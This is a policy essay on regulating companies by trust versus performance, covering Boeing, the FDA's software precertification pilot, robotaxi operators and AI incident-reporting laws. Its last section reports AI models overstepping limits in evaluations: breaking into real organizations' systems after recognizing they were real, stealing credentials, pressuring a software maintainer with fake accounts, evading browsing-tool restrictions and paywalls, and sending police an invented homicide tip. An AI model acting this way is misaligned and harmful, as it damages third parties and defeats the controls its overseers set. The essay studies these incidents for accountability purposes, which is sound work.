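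Prosecutors then relied on Boeing to reform itself. According to PubKGroup, they concluded that the misconduct was limited to particular individuals, so they did not require an independent monitor. Instead, the Department of Justice (2021) had Boeing report on its own compliance program at least every three months.

Boeing improved how it dealt with regulators by training employees to be open with them and setting up procedures to coordinate what it told them. But in May 2024, prosecutors declared that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to extend its anti-fraud program to its factories. Before Boeing certifies to the FAA that a plane is airworthy, its mechanics and inspectors must "stamp" a record to confirm each piece of work. The company had received hundreds of internal reports of improper stamping. In April 2024, it told prosecutors that false stamps had made unfinished steps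 look complete at its 787 factory in South Carolina. The employees involved had not understood the stamping policy.

Boeing had become more open with regulators, but what it told them was still unreliable because some of the factory records behind it were false. The company disclosed the false stamps, and a month later prosecutors used them as evidence against it. Prosecutors could hardly have ignored the stamps, but a company in this position might reasonably wonder whether to disclose the next problem.

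The Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company* records that a judge rejected a proposed guilty plea in December 2024. In May 2025, the government agreed not to prosecute. In return, Boeing agreed to pay another $243.6 million penalty and $444.5 million to the families, and to spend at least $455 million on compliance, safety and quality. It must also hire an independent compliance consultant of its choice, according to Fortune (2025).

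The judge dismissed the charge that November. The Fifth Circuit rejected the families' challenge in March 2026 and refused to rehear it in May (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). Prosecutors can revive the charge if Boeing breaks the new agreement. For now, Boeing has admitted to facts that amount to a federal crime but has no conviction for it, so a repute test based only on convictions would not count this conduct.

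### The FDA's attempt to certify software companies

American medical device law dates from 1976, and developers of medical software may want to update a product far more often than the FDA can review it. In July 2017, the agency launched the Software Precertification Pilot Program to explore whether it could rely more on what it knew about the developer. FDA official Brendan O'Leary told RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, that the aim was to replace "episodic" oversight with something more continuous.

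The FDA chose nine companies, including Apple, from more than 100 applicants, according to Applied Clinical Trials. The number was small because federal agencies need special approval to collect identical information from ten or more organizations.

FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* outlines the plan's four steps. First, the FDA would appraise the company against five "excellence principles": patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity responsibility and a proactive culture. It would then decide whether a particular product needed review before going on sale. If it did, the review would be shorter, because the FDA would already know how the company designed and tested its software. Finally, the company would monitor the product in use and share the results.

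FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) describes two kinds of test. In the first, staff revisited products the agency had already reviewed to see whether a summary of a company appraisal could replace some of the documents. The summary worked best as either a bare statement that the company had passed or a detailed report. Summaries with a level of detail in between raised more questions than they answered, especially for reviewers who had not seen an appraisal themselves.

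In the second, volunteer companies submitted new products for ordinary review, and the FDA compared its decisions with mock applications that used the shorter method. The FDA used only the "De Novo" route, which is for new kinds of devices with low or moderate risk. Few products were available. The route also created a legal problem, because approving a device this way sets conditions for similar later devices, so an experiment with nine companies could have changed the rules for their competitors.

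The agency also could not make participants provide more than existing law required. Participants volunteered a lot of information, but in forms that were hard to compare. Citeline's *US FDA's Software Pre-Cert Program* reported during the pilot that at least one industry group thought the agency needed approval from Congress. The FDA eventually agreed that its plan was not practical without a new law.

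More authority would not have solved all of the pilot's problems. The FDA began its appraisals of companies without fixed criteria so that it could learn what to look for, but the results were too vague to support decisions. It also found that even a good appraisal could not replace checks of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk products, and it could not yet identify low-risk products for which an appraisal alone would be enough. A well-run company can still make a product that misreads a heart rhythm, and the FDA would have to test the product to find out.

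The appraisals were still useful. The FDA learned more from measurements of how a company's processes performed over time than from the written procedures. It collected 250 possible indicators and measures in nine categories, including complaints, defects, security and "rollbacks" (withdrawals of software updates). Steve Silverman, a former head of device compliance at the agency, has argued for another attempt with more support from Congress (Silverman, in *Digital Health Precertification*).

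### What each regulator had to rely on

The table treats the 2021 settlement separately because prosecutors, like the FAA before them, were relying on Boeing's account of itself.

| | 737 MAX certification | Boeing's 2021 settlement | FDA pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of trustworthiness | Approvals by Boeing's delegated employees and briefings by its pilots | Boeing's reports on its compliance program | Site visits, interviews and performance measures |
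| Who checked it | FAA staff, some of whom also had certification work to do | Prosecutors | FDA staff |
| Incentive to keep it up | Continued authority to approve its own designs | Dismissal of the criminal charge | Shorter reviews, if the program became permanent |
| Where it failed | The FAA misunderstood MCAS, and its training evaluators had outdated information | The program did not adequately cover factory records | Vague results, few products and no power to demand data |

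Boeing's incentive to be honest was weak because the reward for silence was immediate. The company could have lost its Level B approval by correcting the FAA in 2016, while silence would not have harmed it if MCAS had never malfunctioned. The FDA's pilot did not test this kind of incentive, because its volunteers did not risk losing any permission by taking part and the agency still reviewed their products in the usual way.

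Past reputation would not have helped the FAA much either. The chief technical pilot's earlier briefing had been accurate, and the evidence that he knew it had become inaccurate was in a private chat. An auditor could have found the problem without judging anyone's character, by comparing Boeing's record of software changes with what the training evaluators had received. An outsider can also check the FDA's indicators, but the company supplies the numbers, and none of the nine categories measures how quickly it reports bad news.

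Even a measure that an auditor can check is reliable only if the records behind it are accurate. At Boeing's South Carolina factory, the quality system showed every required step as complete, and an auditor would have had to inspect the planes to learn that some were not.

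## Can trust in the company replace proof that the system is safe?

The FAA and the FDA each tried to assess a product by judging its maker, but both still had to check the product itself. The robotaxi cases are easier to compare with one another because the companies all wanted to run similar vehicles, often under the same regulator.

| Case | Disclosure | Driving record | Regulator's stated ground | Outcome |
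|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2016 | Openly tested without a permit | Too few miles to judge | No permit | California revoked its cars' registrations |
| Uber, 2018 | Filed no intervention data, because Arizona required none | Killed a pedestrian | The death | Arizona suspended its testing |
| Pony.ai, 2021 | No known concealment | Hit a divider and a sign | The crash | Lost driverless testing |
| Cruise, August 2023 | No concealment alleged | Stalled cars and a collision with a fire truck | "Concerning incidents" | Agreed to halve its fleet |
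| Cruise, October 2023 | Left the dragging out of briefings and reports | Dragged an injured pedestrian | Unsafe cars and misrepresentation | Lost its driverless permits |
| Waymo, 2023 to August 2026 | Explained failures, sometimes only under pressure | Far fewer injury crashes than human drivers | Complete applications and reasonable safety plans | Paid service in 18 counties |
| Waymo, November 2026 | No concealment alleged | Repeatedly entered construction zones | Imminent hazard | Barred from California freeways |
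| Tesla, 2025 to 2026 | Filed some crash reports months late | Hard to judge, because a human supervises | Misleading marketing | Kept its licenses after changing its marketing |
| Zoox, 2022 to 2025 | Certified a car with no steering wheel as compliant | Not in dispute | Doubts about the certification | Federal exemption with conditions |

The two Cruise rows come closest to an experiment on the effect of candor, because the company, the agency and the rules were the same and the decisions were only two months apart. But the harm was also much worse by the second decision, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the omission from the effect of the dragging. Cruise and Pony.ai both lost driverless operation and kept their safety-driver permits, although the DMV accused only Cruise of misrepresentation. Any extra punishment for the omission doesn't appear in the formal terms of Cruise's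 suspension.

Comparing Cruise with Waymo is less informative because their driving records, the harm done and the DMV's powers all differed in the two cases. The Uber, Tesla and Zoox disputes were mostly about which rules applied, so they show little about how much candor helps a company that already has a permit.

The table includes no company that had an excellent driving record but was caught hiding something by a regulator, which is the case that would isolate the effect of candor. It would also leave out any company that hid a failure successfully, so concealment may be less risky than it looks in the table.

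### Smith's argument for judging the company

The cases therefore can't show how much weight regulators should give to trust in a company. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that trust should count more than anything else until a car has a long record. In his February 2026 Senate testimony, he called the trustworthiness of the companies that develop and deploy automated vehicles the "best proxy" for the vehicles' safety.

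He argues that a company drives its cars, through its software and remote staff, so a car is only as safe as the company responsible for it. After a crash, regulators can evaluate how a car performed if the data is available and credible. It is much harder for them to determine a car's safety in advance, but they can assess the company's integrity at that stage.

By 2019, Smith had set out three tests for a trustworthy company in the slides of a talk. According to *The Trustworthy Automated Driving Company*, such a company first shares its safety philosophy: what it is doing, why it thinks that is reasonably safe, and why the public can believe it. Second, it promises to market only what it believes to be safe, to be candid about limits and failures, and to make things right when it fails. Third, it keeps that promise by managing public expectations, supervising the product throughout its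 life, and mitigating harm "promptly, fully, and publicly." Smith's full article on the idea, *The Trustworthy Company*, is forthcoming in the Georgetown Law Journal.

He also lists breaches of trust that regulators should look for early: making exaggerated claims, misrepresenting evidence, neglecting updates, exploiting the litigation process, and forcing victims into confidential settlements. He asks why anyone should believe a company's claim that its system is safe if they can't believe its claim that the system is "full self driving."

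A company can pass the first two tests fairly easily with words. *Beyond Net Risk for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, 2024) grouped the safety pages of Waymo, Zoox, Cruise and Motional under one slogan, "Safety is our #1 priority." Cruise could probably have passed both tests in August 2023. The third test is much harder to fake, but a regulator can apply it properly only after something has gone wrong.

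That is less of a problem than it sounds, because small failures are common. Cruise had 39 crashes in July and August 2023, according to *A Snapshot of Cruise Crash Reporting Transparency* (2023). Regulators could have compared what Cruise reported about each crash with what its cameras had recorded, months before they could have learned anything about the cars' rate of fatal crashes. This is probably the best reason to think that regulators can measure candor sooner than safety.

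Smith's testimony contains no data showing that the cars of more trustworthy companies crash less, and with so few companies in the business, nobody could produce much. Waymo has been more candid than Cruise was and also has a better safety record, which fits his claim, but two companies are too few to show that candor predicts safety.

### How many miles count as proof

Smith's claim that performance is hard to establish in advance rests on arithmetic. If a fleet's true rate is λ events per mile, its chance of driving n miles without an event is e^(−λn). That chance falls to 5 percent when λn is about 3, so after n miles with no events, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, the fleet would very probably have had at least one event.

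Five million miles without injuring a pedestrian therefore leaves an upper bound of 0.6 injuries per million miles. The crash comparison that Waymo publishes implies that human drivers in its cities have about 0.34 pedestrian-injury crashes per million miles, so a company with that record could not yet show that its cars were as safe for pedestrians as ordinary drivers.

Comparing death rates takes far more driving. The American rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no worse. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20 percent, researchers would have to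 observe about 96 deaths, over 8.8 billion miles.

The table applies the 3/n rule to several kinds of event. The first three benchmarks come from Waymo's data on surface streets in the cities where it operates, and the last is Kalra and Paddock's national figure.

| Event | Human rate per million miles | Event-free miles needed to match it | Waymo's count in 271.3 million driverless miles |
|---|---|---|---|
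| Crash with any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | About 180 |
| Crash injuring a pedestrian | 0.34 | 9 million | 7 |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | About 3 |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million | Not listed separately |

California requires far less, only 50,000 driverless miles before a company can apply to deploy. Even if the company injured no one in those miles, the upper bound on its injury crash rate would be 60 per million miles, about 16 times the human rate. The DMV can't be approving companies on that basis, so it must be relying on the rest of the application.

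Stanford CIS's *How Self-Driving Car Makers Measure Their Own Progress* reports Smith's view that no company was likely to drive enough miles to prove statistically that its cars matched a human driver. Waymo has since driven enough to do so for injuries. But it had driven only 7.14 million driverless miles by the end of October 2023, according to *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, so regulators had little evidence when the DMV suspended Cruise. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million, and it adds about 50 million each quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026).

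There are still too few miles to prove safety in terms of deaths. Even with no deaths in 271.3 million miles, the upper bound on the death rate would be about 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is the human rate. A single death would raise the bound to about 1.75. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) offers a method for judging fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes, because the bell-curve models that earlier studies used are inaccurate for such small counts. Waymo would need 44 years at its present pace to drive Kalra and Paddock's 8.8 billion miles.

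An independent study supports Waymo's safety claims on ordinary crashes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), written for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police than human drivers did. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix and 71 percent in Los Angeles but only 35 percent in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). In Waymo's own figures, which cover injury crashes, San Francisco has the largest reduction of the three cities, at 90 percent. Both sources may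 be right because they measure different things, but a regulator would need to decide which measure matters before setting a threshold.

### What the miles leave out

A long record can also go out of date. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, points out that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so the technology may differ from what produced many of those miles. A regulator would never have enough miles if it discarded the old ones after every update. But keeping them all means assuming that the updates made nothing worse, and the regulator would mostly have to take the company's word for that.

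The record doesn't cover every kind of driving either. Waymo compares its crash rates with human driving on surface streets, so its headline figures are little evidence of how safe it is on the freeways it lost in November. Hubbard (2026) reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo now drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger. An empty car has no occupants to injure, while a human-driven car always has at least one, so these miles make Waymo's overall injury rate look better, though not its pedestrian figures.

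The 275-million-mile requirement can also be too strict, because it assumes that nobody knew anything about the car before it started driving. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 mailing-list post, a safety researcher objects that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking abundant precautions first, and that it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence people already had. This objection is reasonable, and it lowers the number of miles needed. But the earlier confidence comes from the company's engineering, so a regulator that accepts fewer miles has to know whether to believe the company's account of how it built the car.

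### Koopman and Wagner's four kinds of evidence

Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, give trust a more limited role than Smith does. They argue that only large-scale deployment can resolve the uncertainty about a car's safety, but that uncertainty makes deployment hard to justify. In their example, a company runs 10 billion miles of simulation, based on 100 million miles of recorded road data and validated by 10 million miles of road tests. Even this would miss many rare hazards. A hazard that arises once in 100 million miles on average has a 37 percent chance of never appearing in 100 million miles of data, and there may be a great many such hazards.

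They propose that a company first do as much testing as is feasible, and that the results support a reasonable expectation that the car is safe enough. Trust has to cover the remaining uncertainty, and they look for three further kinds of evidence. The first is engineering rigor, such as following established safety standards and keeping the data used to validate a system out of its training. The second is feedback from operations, including near misses, which happen more often than crashes and so reveal problems sooner. The third is a transparent safety culture, which they consider essential because the company must act on bad news after it has permission to operate. They explicitly rule out setting a low initial standard on the theory that updates will fix the bugs.

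This is a better basis for a license than trustworthiness alone, because an honest company with poor test results would fail. But it still depends heavily on candor, since near misses are the most useful feedback and outsiders seldom see them. Koopman also thinks low average risk isn't enough. In his 2024 slides, he added that a car should avoid negligent driving and not shift risk unfairly onto particular groups. Waymo's drives into construction zones are a fair example of both problems.

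### Why a safety record depends on candor

Operator-based and performance-based licensing look like alternatives, but a regulator usually sees performance through the company's reports:

reported rate = true rate × share of incidents reported

Suppose two companies each report two incidents per million miles. If the first reports every incident and the second reports only a quarter of them, their true rates are two and eight. A regulator that looks only at reported rates will rate them as equally safe, and will prefer the second company to an honest one that reports three.

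Something like this happened with Cruise, though not necessarily through dishonesty. According to *A Snapshot of Cruise Crash Reporting Transparency*, 31 of Cruise's 39 crashes in July and August 2023 were in NHTSA's database but not in the California DMV's. Seven of the missing crashes involved injuries, and one was the collision with the fire truck. Cruise may have had no duty to report these crashes to the DMV, but anyone who calculated its crash rate from the state's database would have counted only about a fifth of them all. Missing reports affect the equation in the same way whether a company hid them or was never required to file them.

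Underreporting also affects the human side of the comparison. NHTSA estimates that drivers don't report about 32 percent of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises its estimate of the human injury crash rate to compensate. Without this adjustment, Waymo's rate would still be about 74 percent below the human rate. Waymo would have no real advantage only if it were reporting fewer than one in five of its injury crashes and hiding more than 800. That is very unlikely, since injured people go to hospitals, call the police and hire lawyers.

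However, a company can leave out important facts without changing its average much. Cruise omitted one fact about one crash. Disclosing it would barely have changed a rate calculated over millions of miles, but it would have revealed a dangerous defect in the whole fleet. Candor about individual failures therefore matters more than its effect on the statistics suggests.

A regulator can't avoid the problem by running its own tests, either. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with hidden software that let them emit far more nitrogen oxides on the road than in certification tests. Abuelsamid (2021), in *Building Trust in Automated Vehicles Will Take Many Tools*, concluded that cheating is remarkably easy to hide in software. After Uber's car killed Elaine Herzberg, Smith (2018), in *Uber's Fatal Crash*, urged the company not to touch its systems without credible observers present, because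 the data would help only if people could believe it.

### When hiding a failure pays

A company that discloses a failure takes some loss D, which might include repairs, bad publicity and a restricted permit. If it hides the failure, it loses nothing unless someone finds out, in which case it loses D plus a further penalty S for the concealment. If the probability of discovery is p, the average loss from hiding the failure is p(D + S), which is less than D when p is below D/(D + S). For example, if D is 1 and S is 3, the company loses less on average by hiding the failure whenever the chance of discovery is below 25 percent.

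The fines in the Cruise case look very weak by this measure. The most the CPUC could fine Cruise was $112,500. If disclosing a crash would cost a company $10 million in lost service, and that fine were the only extra penalty for hiding it, concealment would pay unless the chance of discovery was about 99 percent or higher. If the company instead stood to lose a permit worth $100 million, the threshold would fall to about 9 percent.

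The threshold depends only on the ratio of S to D, so making disclosure less damaging to the company works as well as making concealment more damaging. In the first example, either halving D or doubling S would lower the threshold from 25 percent to 14. Partial restrictions like Waymo's freeway ban could encourage disclosure by lowering D. A regulator can also raise p with bus cameras, police notices or direct access to footage.

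Economists have studied the same trade-off in law enforcement. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, 1994) showed that the state can invite violators to report themselves, without weakening deterrence, if it charges them about what they would pay on average by staying silent. The state then saves the cost of investigating them. In the terms used here, the regulator sets D at or just below p(D + S).

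Evidence from environmental law suggests that leniency alone isn't enough to get companies to disclose their violations. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) studied a US Environmental Protection Agency program that reduced penalties for companies that disclosed their own violations. It found that facilities were more likely to disclose if they had recently faced enforcement measures, and if the agency offered immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Voluntary disclosure seems to work best when companies believe they are being watched. Robotaxi companies are fewer and more visible than factories, so the result may not apply to them exactly.

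The model also assumes that someone in the company calculates whether to disclose. Cruise had little chance of keeping the dragging from the DMV, so a company that made this calculation would have told the agency. Cruise's managers may have misjudged the odds, but it is at least as likely that nobody considered them, in which case a larger penalty would have changed little.

At Boeing, the employee who led the technical pilots in 2014 expected to take the blame personally if the 737 MAX no longer qualified for cheaper pilot training, while the company and its passengers would suffer most of the harm from his silence. A penalty on the company alone might not have influenced him. This strengthens the case for Britain's offenses for nominated individuals and senior managers.

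### Objections to operator-based licensing

An honest company can still put a dangerous car on the road. Pony.ai's rounding error, for example, had nothing to do with honesty. This is a serious problem for the advice in Smith's 2019 slides to "regulate the company rather than the technology," at least if regulators take it literally. Smith softens the advice by expecting a company to defend its technology in a public safety case, which regulators would question. But a regulator that questions a safety case is judging the technology too, and it should be willing to refuse a permit to a company it trusts completely.

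Companies can also fake candor. *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation and Trust*, an article in the UCLA Journal of Law & Technology, argues that the industry cultivates public trust partly to manage its own testing and deployment without interference from regulators. A company could publish a polished safety report and disclose harmless mistakes while withholding serious ones. Regulators need more than Smith's distinction between being trusted and being trustworthy to tell which companies deserve trust.

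The reporting equation suggests a check that is harder for a company to fake. A regulator can collect incidents from sources the company doesn't control, such as police, hospitals, transit agencies and bus cameras, and see what share of them the company had already reported. If outsiders find 20 incidents and the company had reported 15 of them, it is reporting about 75 percent, and a reported rate of two per million suggests a true rate of about 2.7. The estimated share will usually be too high, because companies are most likely to report incidents they know others have seen. Even so, it gives the regulator a number to use instead of an impression of the company's character, and the company can improve that number only by reporting more.

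Letting officials judge a company's character also invites favoritism. An official could call a politically connected company trustworthy and a troublesome one unfit, and either judgment would be hard to disprove. In his letter to the senators, Smith himself worried that automated driving could give great power to a few companies, or to governments whose favor they are courting. Regulators can reduce the risk by relying on specific conduct, such as missed deadlines, false statements and known errors left uncorrected, and by giving written reasons that a company can appeal. Feldman (2026), in *Can Corporations Be Trusted?*, adds that companies, unlike people, can't claim a violation of personal autonomy when a regulator lets past behavior affect their treatment. Performance standards also leave room for favoritism, because an official must judge what counts as an "imminent hazard" or as "acceptably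 safe."

Licensing based on trust favors established companies, which have had years to build a reputation and hire compliance staff, but licensing based on mileage would favor them much more. Waymo now drives 275 million miles in less than a year and a half, while a newcomer with 100 cars would need more than a decade to drive that far. A newcomer can show on its first day of testing that it reports its failures fully. Regulators could also start newcomers with small pilots, as Koopman and Wagner suggest, so that a company can build a record without exposing a whole city to its mistakes. The paperwork would still be a greater burden for a small company, and a regulator that wants competition may have to help with it.

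The last objection, that harsh penalties make companies say less, can be right if the penalty is for the failure itself. When a regulator suspends a company for a crash that the company reported promptly, it raises D, and other companies will notice. Prosecutors did much the same when they used Boeing's own disclosure of false factory records against it. Raising S makes companies say more, provided they can tell in advance what counts as concealment. If they can't, their lawyers will delay every report and limit it to what they can prove. A regulator can limit this problem by accepting early reports that turn out to be incomplete, and by punishing a company only if it learns of an error and doesn't promptly correct it. Such a rule would have excused Cruise's first messages to regulators, but not its silence after noon on October 3.

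## What AI agent operators must disclose, and what they have disclosed

California requires a permit for robotaxis, which are AI agents that act through cars, but agents that act through websites and software usually don't need one. As of December 2026, no jurisdiction appears to require a general license to deploy such an agent, so a company can give one a browser, an email account and a payment card without government approval.

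A few narrow approvals come close to licensing AI agents. In January 2026, Utah began a trial in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews certain prescriptions for chronic conditions without a doctor approving each one. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, which resembles California's requirement that a company test with safety drivers before it tests without them. China makes companies register many public AI services and assess their security before launch, but the process mainly covers the content a chatbot produces rather than the actions an agent takes.

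Without a permit to suspend, governments have to rely on reporting laws to learn about failures. Most of these laws are new, and they apply to a few companies and to very serious events.

### Who must report, and when

| Law | Who must act | What triggers the duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
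| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Developers of such models with over $500 million in annual revenue | A critical safety incident, defined largely as in California | 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Large frontier developers | Nothing has to go wrong: the law requires a yearly independent audit | Every year from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Developers | A "serious incident" | Without undue delay |
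| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems, postponed to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 depending on the system | Developers, and operators that discover an incident | A serious incident | Usually 15 days, and less for deaths or damage to critical infrastructure |

California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers a death or injury that results from a developer losing control of a model, or from someone stealing or tampering with the model itself. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk," meaning a risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

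Most of what goes wrong with agents falls far below SB 53's threshold for reporting. The law would not require anyone to report an agent that deleted a customer's database, paid the wrong supplier or filed a false form with a government office. Data breach laws would cover some of these cases, if the agent exposed personal information. By comparison, companies testing robotaxis in California must report even hard braking.

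The American laws also apply only to developers. If a bank builds a customer service agent on another company's model and the agent gives away account details, the bank, as the operator, has no duty under any of the three state laws. The EU's rules for high-risk systems do require an operator that discovers a serious incident to inform the developer and the authorities. Those rules cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring, but they don't apply yet. An agent that browses the web for its user would not normally count as high-risk.

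California's deadline for reporting an incident starts the day the developer discovers it. NHTSA's deadline for crashes works similarly, but a company will almost certainly notice a crash, while it may not learn for months what an agent did on someone else's website. A developer that rarely checks what its agents do will therefore have little to report and still comply with the law.

The state fines are small for companies of this size. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU's fines are much more likely to affect a decision about whether to disclose, because they can reach 3 percent of a general-purpose model developer's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

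### What agent developers publish

Because the laws require so little disclosure, most of what outsiders know about agents comes from what developers choose to publish. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer et al., February 2026) examined 30 prominent agents. It found no published results of internal safety testing for 25 of them and no information about third-party testing for 23. Of the 13 most autonomous agents, only four had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself, as opposed to the model inside it.

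A developer may have tested an agent thoroughly and kept the results private, so the index doesn't show that the other agents are unsafe. But regulators can see what Waymo withholds from the public, whereas no agency routinely receives the test results of an ordinary AI agent.

### The intrusions that Anthropic disclosed in July

The most detailed disclosures about agents so far come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They began after OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026, that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records for anything similar and described the results in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

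Anthropic had been testing how well its models could hack. In each test, a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment. Among 141,006 test runs, Anthropic found six in which a model had broken into real systems, affecting three organizations.

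In four of those runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It took login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In each run, it recognized that the company was real but continued. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security firm, and the model used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the firm's systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

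Anthropic began its review on July 23, had found the three incidents by the next day, notified the organizations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. But the earliest incident dated from April, so the company had taken up to three months to notice. The two organizations it reached had not noticed either. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a much larger search brought the count to four incidents, all in test environments from the same partner.

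None of this clearly met California's definition of a critical safety incident, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. So the law probably didn't require Anthropic to disclose that models had broken into real companies.

Anthropic also revised its explanation, which Cruise was slow to do. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. A month later, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed both, saying that the models had reasoned their way past evidence that the systems were real and had been willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic later reran the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the model was not in a simulation, and reported that it still attacked. That result undercuts the company's more comfortable first explanation. An outsider would have struggled to produce it,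 since Anthropic held the records and the model.

That summer, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made a similar disclosure. In July it found that models in its own hacking tests had acted against real people. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. AISI was the operator in that case and Anthropic only the developer, so no AI incident law aimed at developers would have required AISI to report it.

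### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic then widened its search to less serious cases and published the results on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The cases fell into four groups. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on someone else's server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits on its browsing tool. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the server belonged to a university and one of the databases to a state agency.

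Most of these cases had the same cause. According to Anthropic, when Claude could not complete a task as given, it tended to work around the obstacle instead of stopping. The company calls this "persistence," and customers probably like it in ordinary use.

The form that attracted the most attention was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit sending forms. On July 18 the model reached a page about a homicide and used the tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), it wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, though the page did not describe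 a suspect.

The false tip that Anthropic's Claude submitted did no damage. The website's records had it marked as spam, and it never reached investigators. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). That was 81 days after Claude sent it, and the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable."

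Slow reporting is a failure of candor, but slow detection is a different failing. Anthropic first searched for incidents as severe as the July break-ins and turned to milder ones only after finding no more of those, so it probably found the tip well after July. In the earlier cases, it notified the victims within three days of finding the incidents. If it did roughly the same here, most of the 81 days passed before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip. The police still had reason to complain, because a false lead that got past the spam filter could have misdirected a murder inquiry for almost three months.

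The company briefed the White House on the cases that involved government websites and notified each agency concerned. It also switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring reliably detects such behavior. Cruise's leaders rejected a comparable step after their crash.

Rijo points out that Anthropic's account omits the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed and the share of runs in which the behavior appeared. Anthropic reasonably withheld the names of the organizations, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, but those reasons don't explain the missing totals. Waymo was similarly slow to give totals after the San Francisco power outage.

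### Anthropic and Cruise compared

| | Cruise, October 2023 | Anthropic, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst event | A car dragged an injured woman about 20 feet | No injuries; a model sent police an invented homicide tip |
| When employees knew | Within hours | After a search of old transcripts that began in July |
| Legal duty to report | Yes, to NHTSA within one day | Probably none |
| Did the company volunteer the worst fact? | No | Yes, as far as anyone outside can tell |
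| How the authority learned of it | The DMV heard of the dragging from another agency | The police heard of the tip from Anthropic |
| Who else could have discovered it | Witnesses, police, firefighters, the victim and reporters | Website owners, if they checked their logs and could trace the visitor |
| What the company stopped | Nothing until it lost its California permits | Live internet access in its internal evaluations |
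| What it stood to lose | Its permits | Its reputation, and possibly an enforcement case |

Anthropic looks better than Cruise here, but it had less to lose by being candid, because it could truthfully describe the events it disclosed as having minimal impact. Cruise had to disclose that its car had badly hurt someone. The July break-ins were a harder test of Anthropic's candor. It disclosed those too, though by then OpenAI had already admitted to something worse.

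The two cases differ most in who else could have found out. The dragging happened in public, and reporters learned of it within days. The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their records for 81 days without knowing that an AI had written it. In July, neither of the organizations that Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusion. One sign that outsiders can sometimes detect an agent is that the operator of da.gd, a link-shortening service that Claude had used, contacted Anthropic. But an agent's visit to a website can look much like anyone else's, so a company that hid an incident would face far less risk of discovery than Cruise did.

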